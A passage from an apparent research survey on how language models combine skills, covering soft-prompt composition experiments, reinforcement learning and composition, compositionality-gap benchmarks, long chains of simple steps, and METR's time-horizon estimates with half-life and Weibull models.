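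So the models seem to have learned something general about combining skills, beyond particular sets of them. But they had presumably seen metaphor and the other skills in their original training, so the fine-tuning may have partly drawn out an ability they already had. The task is also easier than tasks that combine skills in steps, where a later step often needs the result of an earlier one, because a writer can add a metaphor to a paragraph without first getting the argument right.

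### Two learned skills in one model call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tests skills that do depend on one another in this way. Each skill is a soft prompt, a short block of numbers placed in front of a model's input in place of words. The researchers adjusted each block until it made the model perform one operation, without changing the model itself. Six of the skills transform strings of digits, for example by moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Another six edit a name or a total in a short record.

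The researchers then asked for two operations in a row and always supplied the right skills in the right order. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping neighbours then gives 66747328. In the one-call condition, the model received both blocks together and had to write the final answer directly. In the two-call condition, it wrote the result of the first operation, then received that result as the input for the second.

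| Task and model | Mean accuracy, one call | Mean accuracy, two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill failed to develop; without that run, it is 98.1%. Weak skills don't explain the one-call failures. Counting repeated training runs separately, 70 of the 72 digit skills reached 90% on their own, so the product rule gives at least 81% for any pair of those 70. All 27 ordered pairs of digit operations fell significantly below their own product-rule estimates on every model.

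Two calls also give the model more computation and put the intermediate result into its input, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helps. This may not matter much to an evaluator, because the model and its skills are the same in both conditions, and a scaffold that splits one request into two takes the system from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

A positive control shows that these models can do two things in one call. The researchers had trained each digit skill alongside operations that the base model already knew, such as reversing a string. When they paired the new skills with these operations, median one-call accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four digit models. Accuracy was less consistent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 26 of 108 combinations of skill, training run and partner fell below 90% when the familiar operation came first. The base model already knew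 the partner operations, and they had also been trained alongside the new skills, so the control doesn't show which of these two factors mattered.

To test the effect of familiarity in two of the Qwen models, the researchers retrained each skill next to particular learned partners. Median accuracy on those pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained block that performed the same operation at least 90% of the time when used alone, and accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had apparently adapted to the particular numbers in their partners rather than to the operations the partners performed.

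When the researchers retrained one skill in a failed pair on eight examples of the combination, the pair worked better, but the retrained skill's median accuracy on its own fell to between 1% and 23%. It stayed at 89% or more when they also trained the skill on its original task at the same time. They tested transfer on only one set of skills, using far more examples. Accuracy reached 90.4% on the pairs used in retraining, but only 10.4% on pairs whose first skill had not been included.

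Much of this is probably specific to soft prompts. When the researchers wrote the record-editing skills as ordinary instructions with worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs. The written instructions also gave the model more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt format. Current agents mostly receive their skills as text or code and write down intermediate results, so the one-call figures are a poor guide to their performance.

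### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Developers rely on it heavily to improve reasoning, so it matters whether it teaches models to combine skills or only improves each skill separately.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. They repeated this for several pairs. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, and on one geometry skill it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, accuracy mostly rose by a few points or not at all. For example, the model learned about greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials, but got no better at problems that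 combine them.

Scores on two pairs of skills rose by 7.5 and 15 points. The gains shrank when Sun and colleagues swapped one skill in the pair for a related one, and often vanished when they swapped both. They conclude that reinforcement learning can help a model combine skills only if the skills are conceptually close and well practised.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with an invented task. They wrote 25 functions that alter strings, for instance by removing vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. One copy of the model practised single functions and another practised nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used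 functions that neither copy had practised during reinforcement learning.

The copy that practised single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. It stayed below 25% on pairs, where the product rule predicts 81%, and near zero on chains of three. The copy that practised pairs got 64% of new pairs right. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to around 30% on chains of three, which it had never practised, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

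Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, without reinforcement learning. It scored only 15% on new pairs and never above 2.6% on chains of three, so practice on pairs wasn't enough by itself.

The errors help explain the difference. In chains of three functions, more than half of the other copies' failures came from ignoring the composition, for example by working out only one function. The copy that had practised pairs with reinforcement learning never did this, and it mostly failed by getting an individual function wrong. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), which gave models examples in the prompt without retraining them, likewise stresses the importance of recognising that a task is composed and matching each skill to its step.

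Practising composition on strings also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown but had practised composition only on strings solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with about 17% without the string practice. A model that had the string practice but not the basics failed completely.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found so little composition because its training never rewarded it. Their results from the copy of their model that practised single functions support this. But their notation, such as func_2(func_16(x)), states which functions to apply and in what order, whereas Sun and colleagues chose OMEGA's problems so that a solver can't finish them by applying one skill and then the other. So practice on combined problems might help much less with OMEGA's mathematics than it did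 with strings.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it did not help, even though the model could solve the parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for strings that pass through four functions. Scores stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning but reached about 40% after a warm-up on composed examples. Reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50% with half the training budget.

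These results are consistent if the outcome depends on what a model can already do before training. A model that never solves a combined problem gets no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs, and it had presumably been trained on plenty of computer code, in which nested functions are common. The algebra model may have had no such head start. The component skills matter as well. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model reached 37% on the paper's hardest test when it learned the component skills first and then practised combinations with reinforcement learning, compared with 10% when it was fine-tuned directly on combined examples.

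Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a trained model's advantage over the original shrinks when the original gets many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mainly makes existing good answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern on single functions and pairs, but on chains of five functions the advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* similarly found that, after reinforcement learning, a network whose entire earlier training was known solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore rejects the view that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do.

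Chains with the same number of parts can also differ in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by their structure. Models mastered expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d), whose halves can be worked out separately, before deeply nested ones. They had lasting trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). Both examples have three operations, so a difficulty estimate based only on the number of steps would be the same for each.

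### From invented tasks to larger models

Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a skill. That control lets them attribute the change to practice on pairs or to a single linking fact. A frontier model has already trained on vast numbers of tasks that mix skills, so it may already combine skills in the ways these small models had to learn. An experiment on strings can't show which combinations a frontier model still lacks, or how close it is to acquiring them.

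The nearest evidence comes from somewhat larger models on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) takes existing problems that have checkable answers and joins them so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, reinforcement learning on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for composed tasks, and that training on composed tasks also improves the separate skills.

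If that asymmetry holds in frontier models, a developer could produce a jump in capability by changing a model's training problems, without making the model larger and perhaps with only a small rise in its scores on the component skills. The cause is harder to isolate here than in the experiments with invented strings. A two-part problem is longer and harder than either of its parts, and these models had already learned some mathematics before the experiments, so some of the gain may come from training on harder problems rather than from learning to combine skills.

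## Tests that score the parts and the whole on the same model

Outsiders can measure how well a frontier model combines skills, though they can't retrain it to see how it learned to do so. They usually give the same model a whole task and each of its parts separately, then compare the scores.

### The paired design

In a paired test, every item consists of a combined question and a separate question for each of its parts. The tester asks each question in a fresh conversation. If the second part depends on the first, the question for the second part includes the correct answer to the first. The tester then compares how often the model got the combined question right with how often it got both parts right.

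*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) credits Press and colleagues (2022) with documenting a "compositionality gap" this way. They asked GPT-3 family models questions that needed two facts, and the models often knew both facts but answered the question incorrectly. The gap is the share of items where a model gets every part right alone, minus the share where it gets the whole right. Here is an invented result for 100 two-part questions.

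| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| At least one part wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model got both parts right 75 times and the whole right 50 times, so the gap is 25 points. Some researchers instead count the 30 items on which the model got both parts right but the whole wrong. Others divide those 30 by 75 and report a failure rate of 40%. The same answers can produce a figure of 25, 30 or 40, so it helps to check which measure a study uses before comparing it with another.

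### A commonsense choice followed by a sum

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a paired test of 61 open models with 1.5 billion to 141 billion parameters. Experts wrote questions that each need one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation. In one, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. The combined question asks how many items go into the cabinet. The commonsense part asks which items go in, and the arithmetic part lists those items and asks for the total, which is five.

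Median accuracy was above 85% on each part, and the models got both parts right in nearly 75% of cases. Their median accuracy on the combined questions was only 42%. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score on the combined questions, 73.3%, although it got both parts right 90.0% of the time. The gap was as large for models trained specifically to reason as for the others.

Alazraki and colleagues also gave 16 of the models two older tests in which both steps are of the same kind, and the gap almost disappeared.

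| Test | Steps | Both parts right (average) | Whole right (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoMa | Commonsense, then arithmetic | 80% | 51% |
| Bamboogle | Two facts | 53% | 52% |
| MultiArith | Two arithmetic operations | 98% | 97% |

When models failed a Bamboogle question, they had usually missed one of the facts, but in about three-quarters of AgentCoMa failures, they had got both parts right. But the gap isn't always small when the steps are of the same kind. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that on two-fact questions that cross languages, models failed up to 18% of the time despite answering both parts correctly.

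Bamboogle also shows why the paired comparison is better than multiplying average scores. DeepSeek R1 8B knew both facts for 42.4% of the questions but answered only 36.8% of the combined questions correctly, a gap of 5.6 points. Multiplying its scores on the first facts (63.2%) and the second (45.6%) hides this gap. The product is only 29%, which is too low because the model's correct answers fell largely on the same items.

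People did not have this trouble with AgentCoMa. Alazraki and colleagues recruited 45 non-experts, who worked by hand and got 82.8% of the combined questions right. They got both parts right on 78.9% of the items. This figure may be slightly lower because different people answered the parts and the whole of each item.

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the mixture because it is rare in training data. They used a statistical measure of how familiar a text is to a model and found that the combined questions were less familiar than their parts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives the idea some support. Its models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday in separate questions, but in most set-ups they rarely got the birthday right for a held-out group of people when one question required both steps.

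Alazraki and colleagues also traced which neurons contributed to the answers in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the combined questions overlapped 39% with those for arithmetic and only 3% with those for commonsense, as if the model treated the whole question as arithmetic. But some of the overlap with arithmetic would probably appear even in a model that combined the two skills perfectly. The method finds neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and the combined question has the same answer as the arithmetic part, while the answer to the commonsense part is a list of objects.

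The combined questions also contain numbers that could distract a model from the commonsense choice. To test this, the researchers added the same numbers to the commonsense part. Llama 3.3 70B lost about 2 points, compared with a gap of 17, so distraction explains little of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points, compared with a gap of 35, so distraction may explain much of the gap for small models.

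### Checking that the model knows the parts

A model may answer a part correctly once and get it wrong when the wording changes. An ordinary paired test then counts unreliable knowledge as a failure to combine. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed such cases in *Composition Collapse* with two filters. They first asked about each fact in several wordings and kept only items for which the model always answered correctly. They then asked each sub-question alone and dropped any item with an error. Among the remaining items, they counted how often the model got the combined question wrong.

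The questions needed between 2 and 11 historical dates, for instance to put four events in order. With the second filter alone, failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Shaky knowledge therefore accounts for some of the apparent gap, but not most of it.

Three small models knew the individual facts almost equally well, with 88% to 90% stability, but failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions that passed the filters. Testing only the individual facts would have shown almost no difference between the models. These failure rates come from very few questions, though, and the 47% is 9 out of 19. With six facts, every model with enough items to score failed at least two-thirds of the time.

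The filters check whether a model knows the facts but not whether it can perform the operation that joins them, so a model that sorts badly will appear to be bad at combining facts. This may matter a good deal, because with four facts Qwen3-8B failed 93% of the ranking questions but only 38% of the questions that asked which events came after a given one.

Marking errors inflate gaps too. Yu, Xing and colleagues reviewed 251 of the failures and found that in 28% the model's reasoning was largely correct and the fault lay in the format or the scoring. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), which split mathematics questions at milestones, had a similar problem. It found a composition gap in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model, and in 24% to 37% after excluding cases that a GPT-5.5 review attributed to marking errors. These errors don't cancel out when a tester subtracts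 one score from the other, because the answer to a whole problem is usually longer and harder to mark than the answer to a part.

Some failures remain even when a model can solve each part of a problem and is given the answers to those parts. In one family of problems, a model solved both milestones separately in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts when given both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

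### The weaker of two capabilities

A paired test needs matching questions for the parts and the whole, which are hard to write for broad abilities such as coding. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared broad abilities more loosely, using 100 prompts for each of seven capabilities, including reasoning, coding and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs of capabilities. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models from 2024, with human ratings of other answers as a guide.

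In 58 cases, a model was clearly better at one capability of a pair than at the other. In 38 of those cases, its score on tasks that needed both was lower than either single score. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 66 on reasoning and 62 on images, but 54 on tasks that needed both. In the other 20 cases, the combined score fell between the two single scores, but closer to the lower one.

When a model scored lower on a pair of capabilities than on either one alone, harder prompts may be part of the reason. The Spanish and reasoning pair mostly avoids this problem because its prompts were translations of the English reasoning prompts. On those, 12 of the 17 models scored within about two points of their ordinary reasoning score, so adding Spanish changed most models' scores little when difficulty was held roughly constant.

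Zhong and colleagues also targeted one capability at a time by adding written advice to the prompt. For Claude 3 Haiku, which was weaker at images than at reasoning, advice about images raised the image score by 3.7 points, lowered the reasoning score by 1.4, and raised the joint score, on tasks that needed both, by 4.6. Advice about reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.9 points, lowered the image score by 1.0, and lowered the joint score by 3.5. In ten comparisons across two models, one capability improved while the other declined, and the joint score moved in the same direction as the weaker one in nine of them. This is consistent with the hardest required step limiting performance on a composed task, although these scores are grades for quality, not success rates.

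### Single actions and workflows

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests single actions and workflows separately. Models wrote code for transactions on a copy of a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are hard to reverse, so mistakes on a real one are costly. The benchmark has 62 single-action tasks, such as transferring a token, and 45 workflows of two to six steps.

DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 50% of the points for single actions and 81% of those for workflows. Devstral-2512 earned 47% and 0.5%. Someone who had seen only the single-action scores would have expected the two models to perform about equally on workflows.

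A model's two scores come from tests with different rules, so the difference between them is not a compositionality gap. The model gets one call and no feedback on a single action, but in a workflow it can plan, inspect the result of each transaction and try again. That probably explains how the workflow score could be higher. Devstral-2512's collapse also came largely from repeated errors in the required code format, which a better scaffold might have caught.

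A combined task can also be easier than its parts for other reasons. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did better on questions that joined several geographical conditions than on questions about one condition, presumably because each extra condition gave them another clue to the answer.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The strongest models in AgentCoMa's main results were open models that are now old. In a smaller test of closed models, Alazraki and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash got 92% of the first parts, 94% of the second parts and 71% of the combined questions right. Its errors on the two parts add up to 14%, so it got both parts right at least 86% of the time. The gap between that and its score on the combined questions was therefore at least 15 points.

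Results on newer models mostly compare the whole with the average of its parts, which can make the gap look too large. In *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test of following instructions for cleaning up data, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 75.9% on five subtasks and scored 50.6% when it had to combine them. GPT-5.5 went from 71.6% to 51.8%, a drop of about 20 points. Its weakest subtask score was 57.7%. If the combined task needs all five subtasks, GPT-5.5 would have lost about 14 of those points even if it had combined them perfectly. The product rule, which assumes independent errors, would predict a score of 18%, far below what GPT-5.5 achieved.

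A small gap can be equally misleading, because a model that can rarely do the parts has little room to score lower on the whole. On a harder set of subtasks in the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 26.1% on the subtasks and scored 24.7% on the combination.

*WordEval* (November 2026) has the most recent scores. It tests agents on edits to Word documents, either one at a time or several in one request. All eight agents did worse on combined requests, by 3.2 to 19.1 points. Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 5 completed 87.5% of the single edits and 84.4% of the combined requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 both completed about 58% of the single edits, but Gemini completed 49.0% of the combined requests and GLM completed 39.6%. Three people doing the same tasks averaged 82.8% overall, and Claude Code averaged 87.1%.

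These figures are again averages, not paired shares. Two independent edits that each succeed 87.5% of the time would both succeed 77% of the time, so Opus 5 also scored higher than the product rule predicts, assuming each edit was about as hard in a combined request as alone.

Models have also improved at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B could not combine two newly taught facts this way, but sometimes could if one fact was already familiar. Ryan Greenblatt tested later models on familiar facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of the two-fact questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, though Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

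The gap has probably narrowed for the best models on short tasks, but the evidence comes from different tests, so it can't show by how much. The WordEval scores suggest that some current models still do much worse when they have to combine skills.

### One prompt or several steps

The main weakness of these tests is that they measure a gap under one set-up, which an agent may not use. For example, an agent could split an AgentCoMa question into its two sub-questions, put them to the model in separate calls, and pass the first answer into the second. If it split the question correctly, it would succeed about as often as the model gets both parts right, and most of the gap would disappear.

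Alazraki and colleagues tried a weaker version of this, prompting the model to write and answer its own sub-questions within one response. The average gap fell only from 29 points to 27.

Separate calls improved accuracy much more for models that read images. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, showed models pictures of written questions. The models answered directly in one condition and, in the other, first copied out the text and then answered the copied question in a second call. The second call raised Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy from 55% to 74%. The improvement was 22 points for the weakest model and only 0.4 for the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose developers had trained it on documents such as invoices and forms.

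Splitting the task doesn't always help. Molmo-7B got 59% right when it counted objects in photographs directly, but only 25% when it first listed the objects and then counted the list. It did poorly on each step alone, and its developers may have trained it to count in one step. *Primitives and Paths* warns that isolated tests may miss skills that a model shows only as part of a larger task.

More reasoning within a single response can also close much of the gap. Yu, Xing and colleagues first limited Qwen3-8B to a few sentences of reasoning. When they let it reason at length, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they rechecked. Results for models that process audio are less consistent. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) found that written reasoning improved all four models it tested on factual questions, but made two of them worse at mathematics.

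Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good scaffold turns an unfamiliar task into calls that each look familiar to the model. Their scaffold stores the full input outside the model, and the model writes code that selects small pieces and sends each to a fresh call. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, with and without the scaffold, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without the scaffold, the model often did better on the short tasks, but with the scaffold it kept much more of its performance on the long ones.

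A simpler scaffold let the model write code but not make fresh calls. It did well when a program could solve the task, but poorly when each piece needed a judgement about meaning. The earlier two-call experiment with soft prompts suggests the same pattern.

Results for robots also depend heavily on the system. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) reports that Pi0.5, a model trained to control robots, scored 83.3% on single skills and 15.8% on combined tasks with one type of robot arm. In a small trial in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), the same model failed all ten attempts to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book, while a general-purpose frontier agent controlling the robot succeeded in all ten. Pi0.5's training for that trial had not included putting a pen on a book, so it may have lacked one of the skills as well as the ability to combine them.

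A large gap under one prompt is therefore a poor safety margin, and a small gap on two-part questions is only limited evidence that a model will finish a longer task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives a mathematical argument that a long task can put a model in situations that never occur when it practises the skills separately, and that even perfect accuracy on the separate skills places no limit on its error rate there.

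## Tests that make a chain of easy steps longer

Most of the paired tests join only two or three parts. A researcher can isolate the effect of length on a model by repeating one easy step many times, so that the hundredth step needs only the skills the first did.

### Looking up numbers and adding them

Sinha and colleagues' formula for horizon length assumes constant step accuracy, but they also built an experiment that drops this assumption. They give the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the dictionary and the words are supplied, the model doesn't need outside knowledge or have to plan its next step.

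Seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters each attempted the task 100 times, answering immediately without writing out any reasoning. On the first turn, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect, so a test of that turn alone would have rated those five about equal. Over later turns, the larger models generally lasted longer. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

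The models were also almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, they slowly got worse, but still did much better than on the full task. Most of the trouble therefore seems to come from combining two skills, keeping a total and looking things up, in a task most people would consider trivial.

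### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed at its first mistake. They also score each turn on its own by checking whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this second measure fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the growing length of the conversation or the effect of the model's earlier mistakes on its later turns.

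To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length does some harm by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly had this problem. But models of all sizes, including the largest, did worse as the researchers put more errors into the history. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may make them more likely to err when the history is full of mistakes.

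The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

It isn't clear that the reasoning itself protected the Qwen3 models. The set-up deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning about a new turn didn't refer back to their old answers, so the history may simply have had less effect on them. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed old turns. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma models improved at first but ran out of room for text, and the reasoning Qwen3 models made new mistakes while checking.

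Errors caused by earlier errors can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns, because each run counted as failed at its first mistake. Such errors matter more in tasks where an agent can still recover. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household chores in a text game. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it still lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

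Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. The researchers put many words into a single message and looked for the longest list that a model could add up at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These counts are from 2025, and developers have since replaced all these models. A network can, in principle, add a list of numbers in parallel, so a high count doesn't prove that it can carry out thousands of steps in sequence.

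### Timing tasks with people

The length of a running sum can be counted in steps, but a software project has no such natural unit. METR instead measures a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. A two-hour task is one that takes a skilled professional new to the project two hours. This doesn't directly measure how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

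Time Horizon 1.1, the suite behind METR's estimates from the first half of 2026, has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically attempted each task about four times, but that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

An agent attempts every task several times, and a script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a note on its modelling from March, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where t is the length of the task:

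success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a sixth if β is 0.75. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less in the fit. METR estimates the range of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve.

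### How uncertain the estimates are

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the suite contains few very long tasks and none over 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do most of them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

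The estimates for the strongest models also depend on details that seem unimportant. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on such short tasks, so a few failures there make the curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

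Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved greatly over its predecessor. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

The human times are another weak point. METR calculates that 80% of single attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. Correcting for that might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler (2026) points to a bias in the other direction in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and including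 them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is expected, since an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

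However, a longer horizon may not always mean a proportionally better model. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A slightly better model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Their curves, which allow for the flat stretch, beat a version of METR's curve at predicting results on unseen families of tasks, on all twelve measures they tried. Much of that gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it matters less for current ones. There could be another flat stretch beyond the roughly 30-hour tasks where this suite ends.

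### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain it. The simplest explanation is the constant failure rate per minute of human time that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. If an agent completes half of all tasks of length T, its success rate on tasks of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply work for two days to finish a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

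Solving 2^(−t/T) = p for t gives the horizon for any success rate p, which is t = T × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, T, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to early 2025, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

Like the product rule, Ord's model treats a long task as many subtasks that must all succeed, so it gives the same chance of success whether an hour's work is described as one task or as six ten-minute ones. But the model also implies that agents rarely recover from mistakes and that an agent ten hours into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun.

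Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the rate rises with time, and if it is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with leading models mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the claim that the rate is constant.

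The three curves are hard to tell apart where there is plenty of data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven. In METR's March note, a Weibull curve predicted unseen tasks about as well as the logistic. But the three curves differ greatly at very high success rates. Here is what each implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with k and β chosen so that the last two curves nearly agree at 80%.

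| | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 49 min | 31 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 53 min |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 37% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 26% |

Ord reports an even wider gap between the curves when they are fitted to real data, with a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks.

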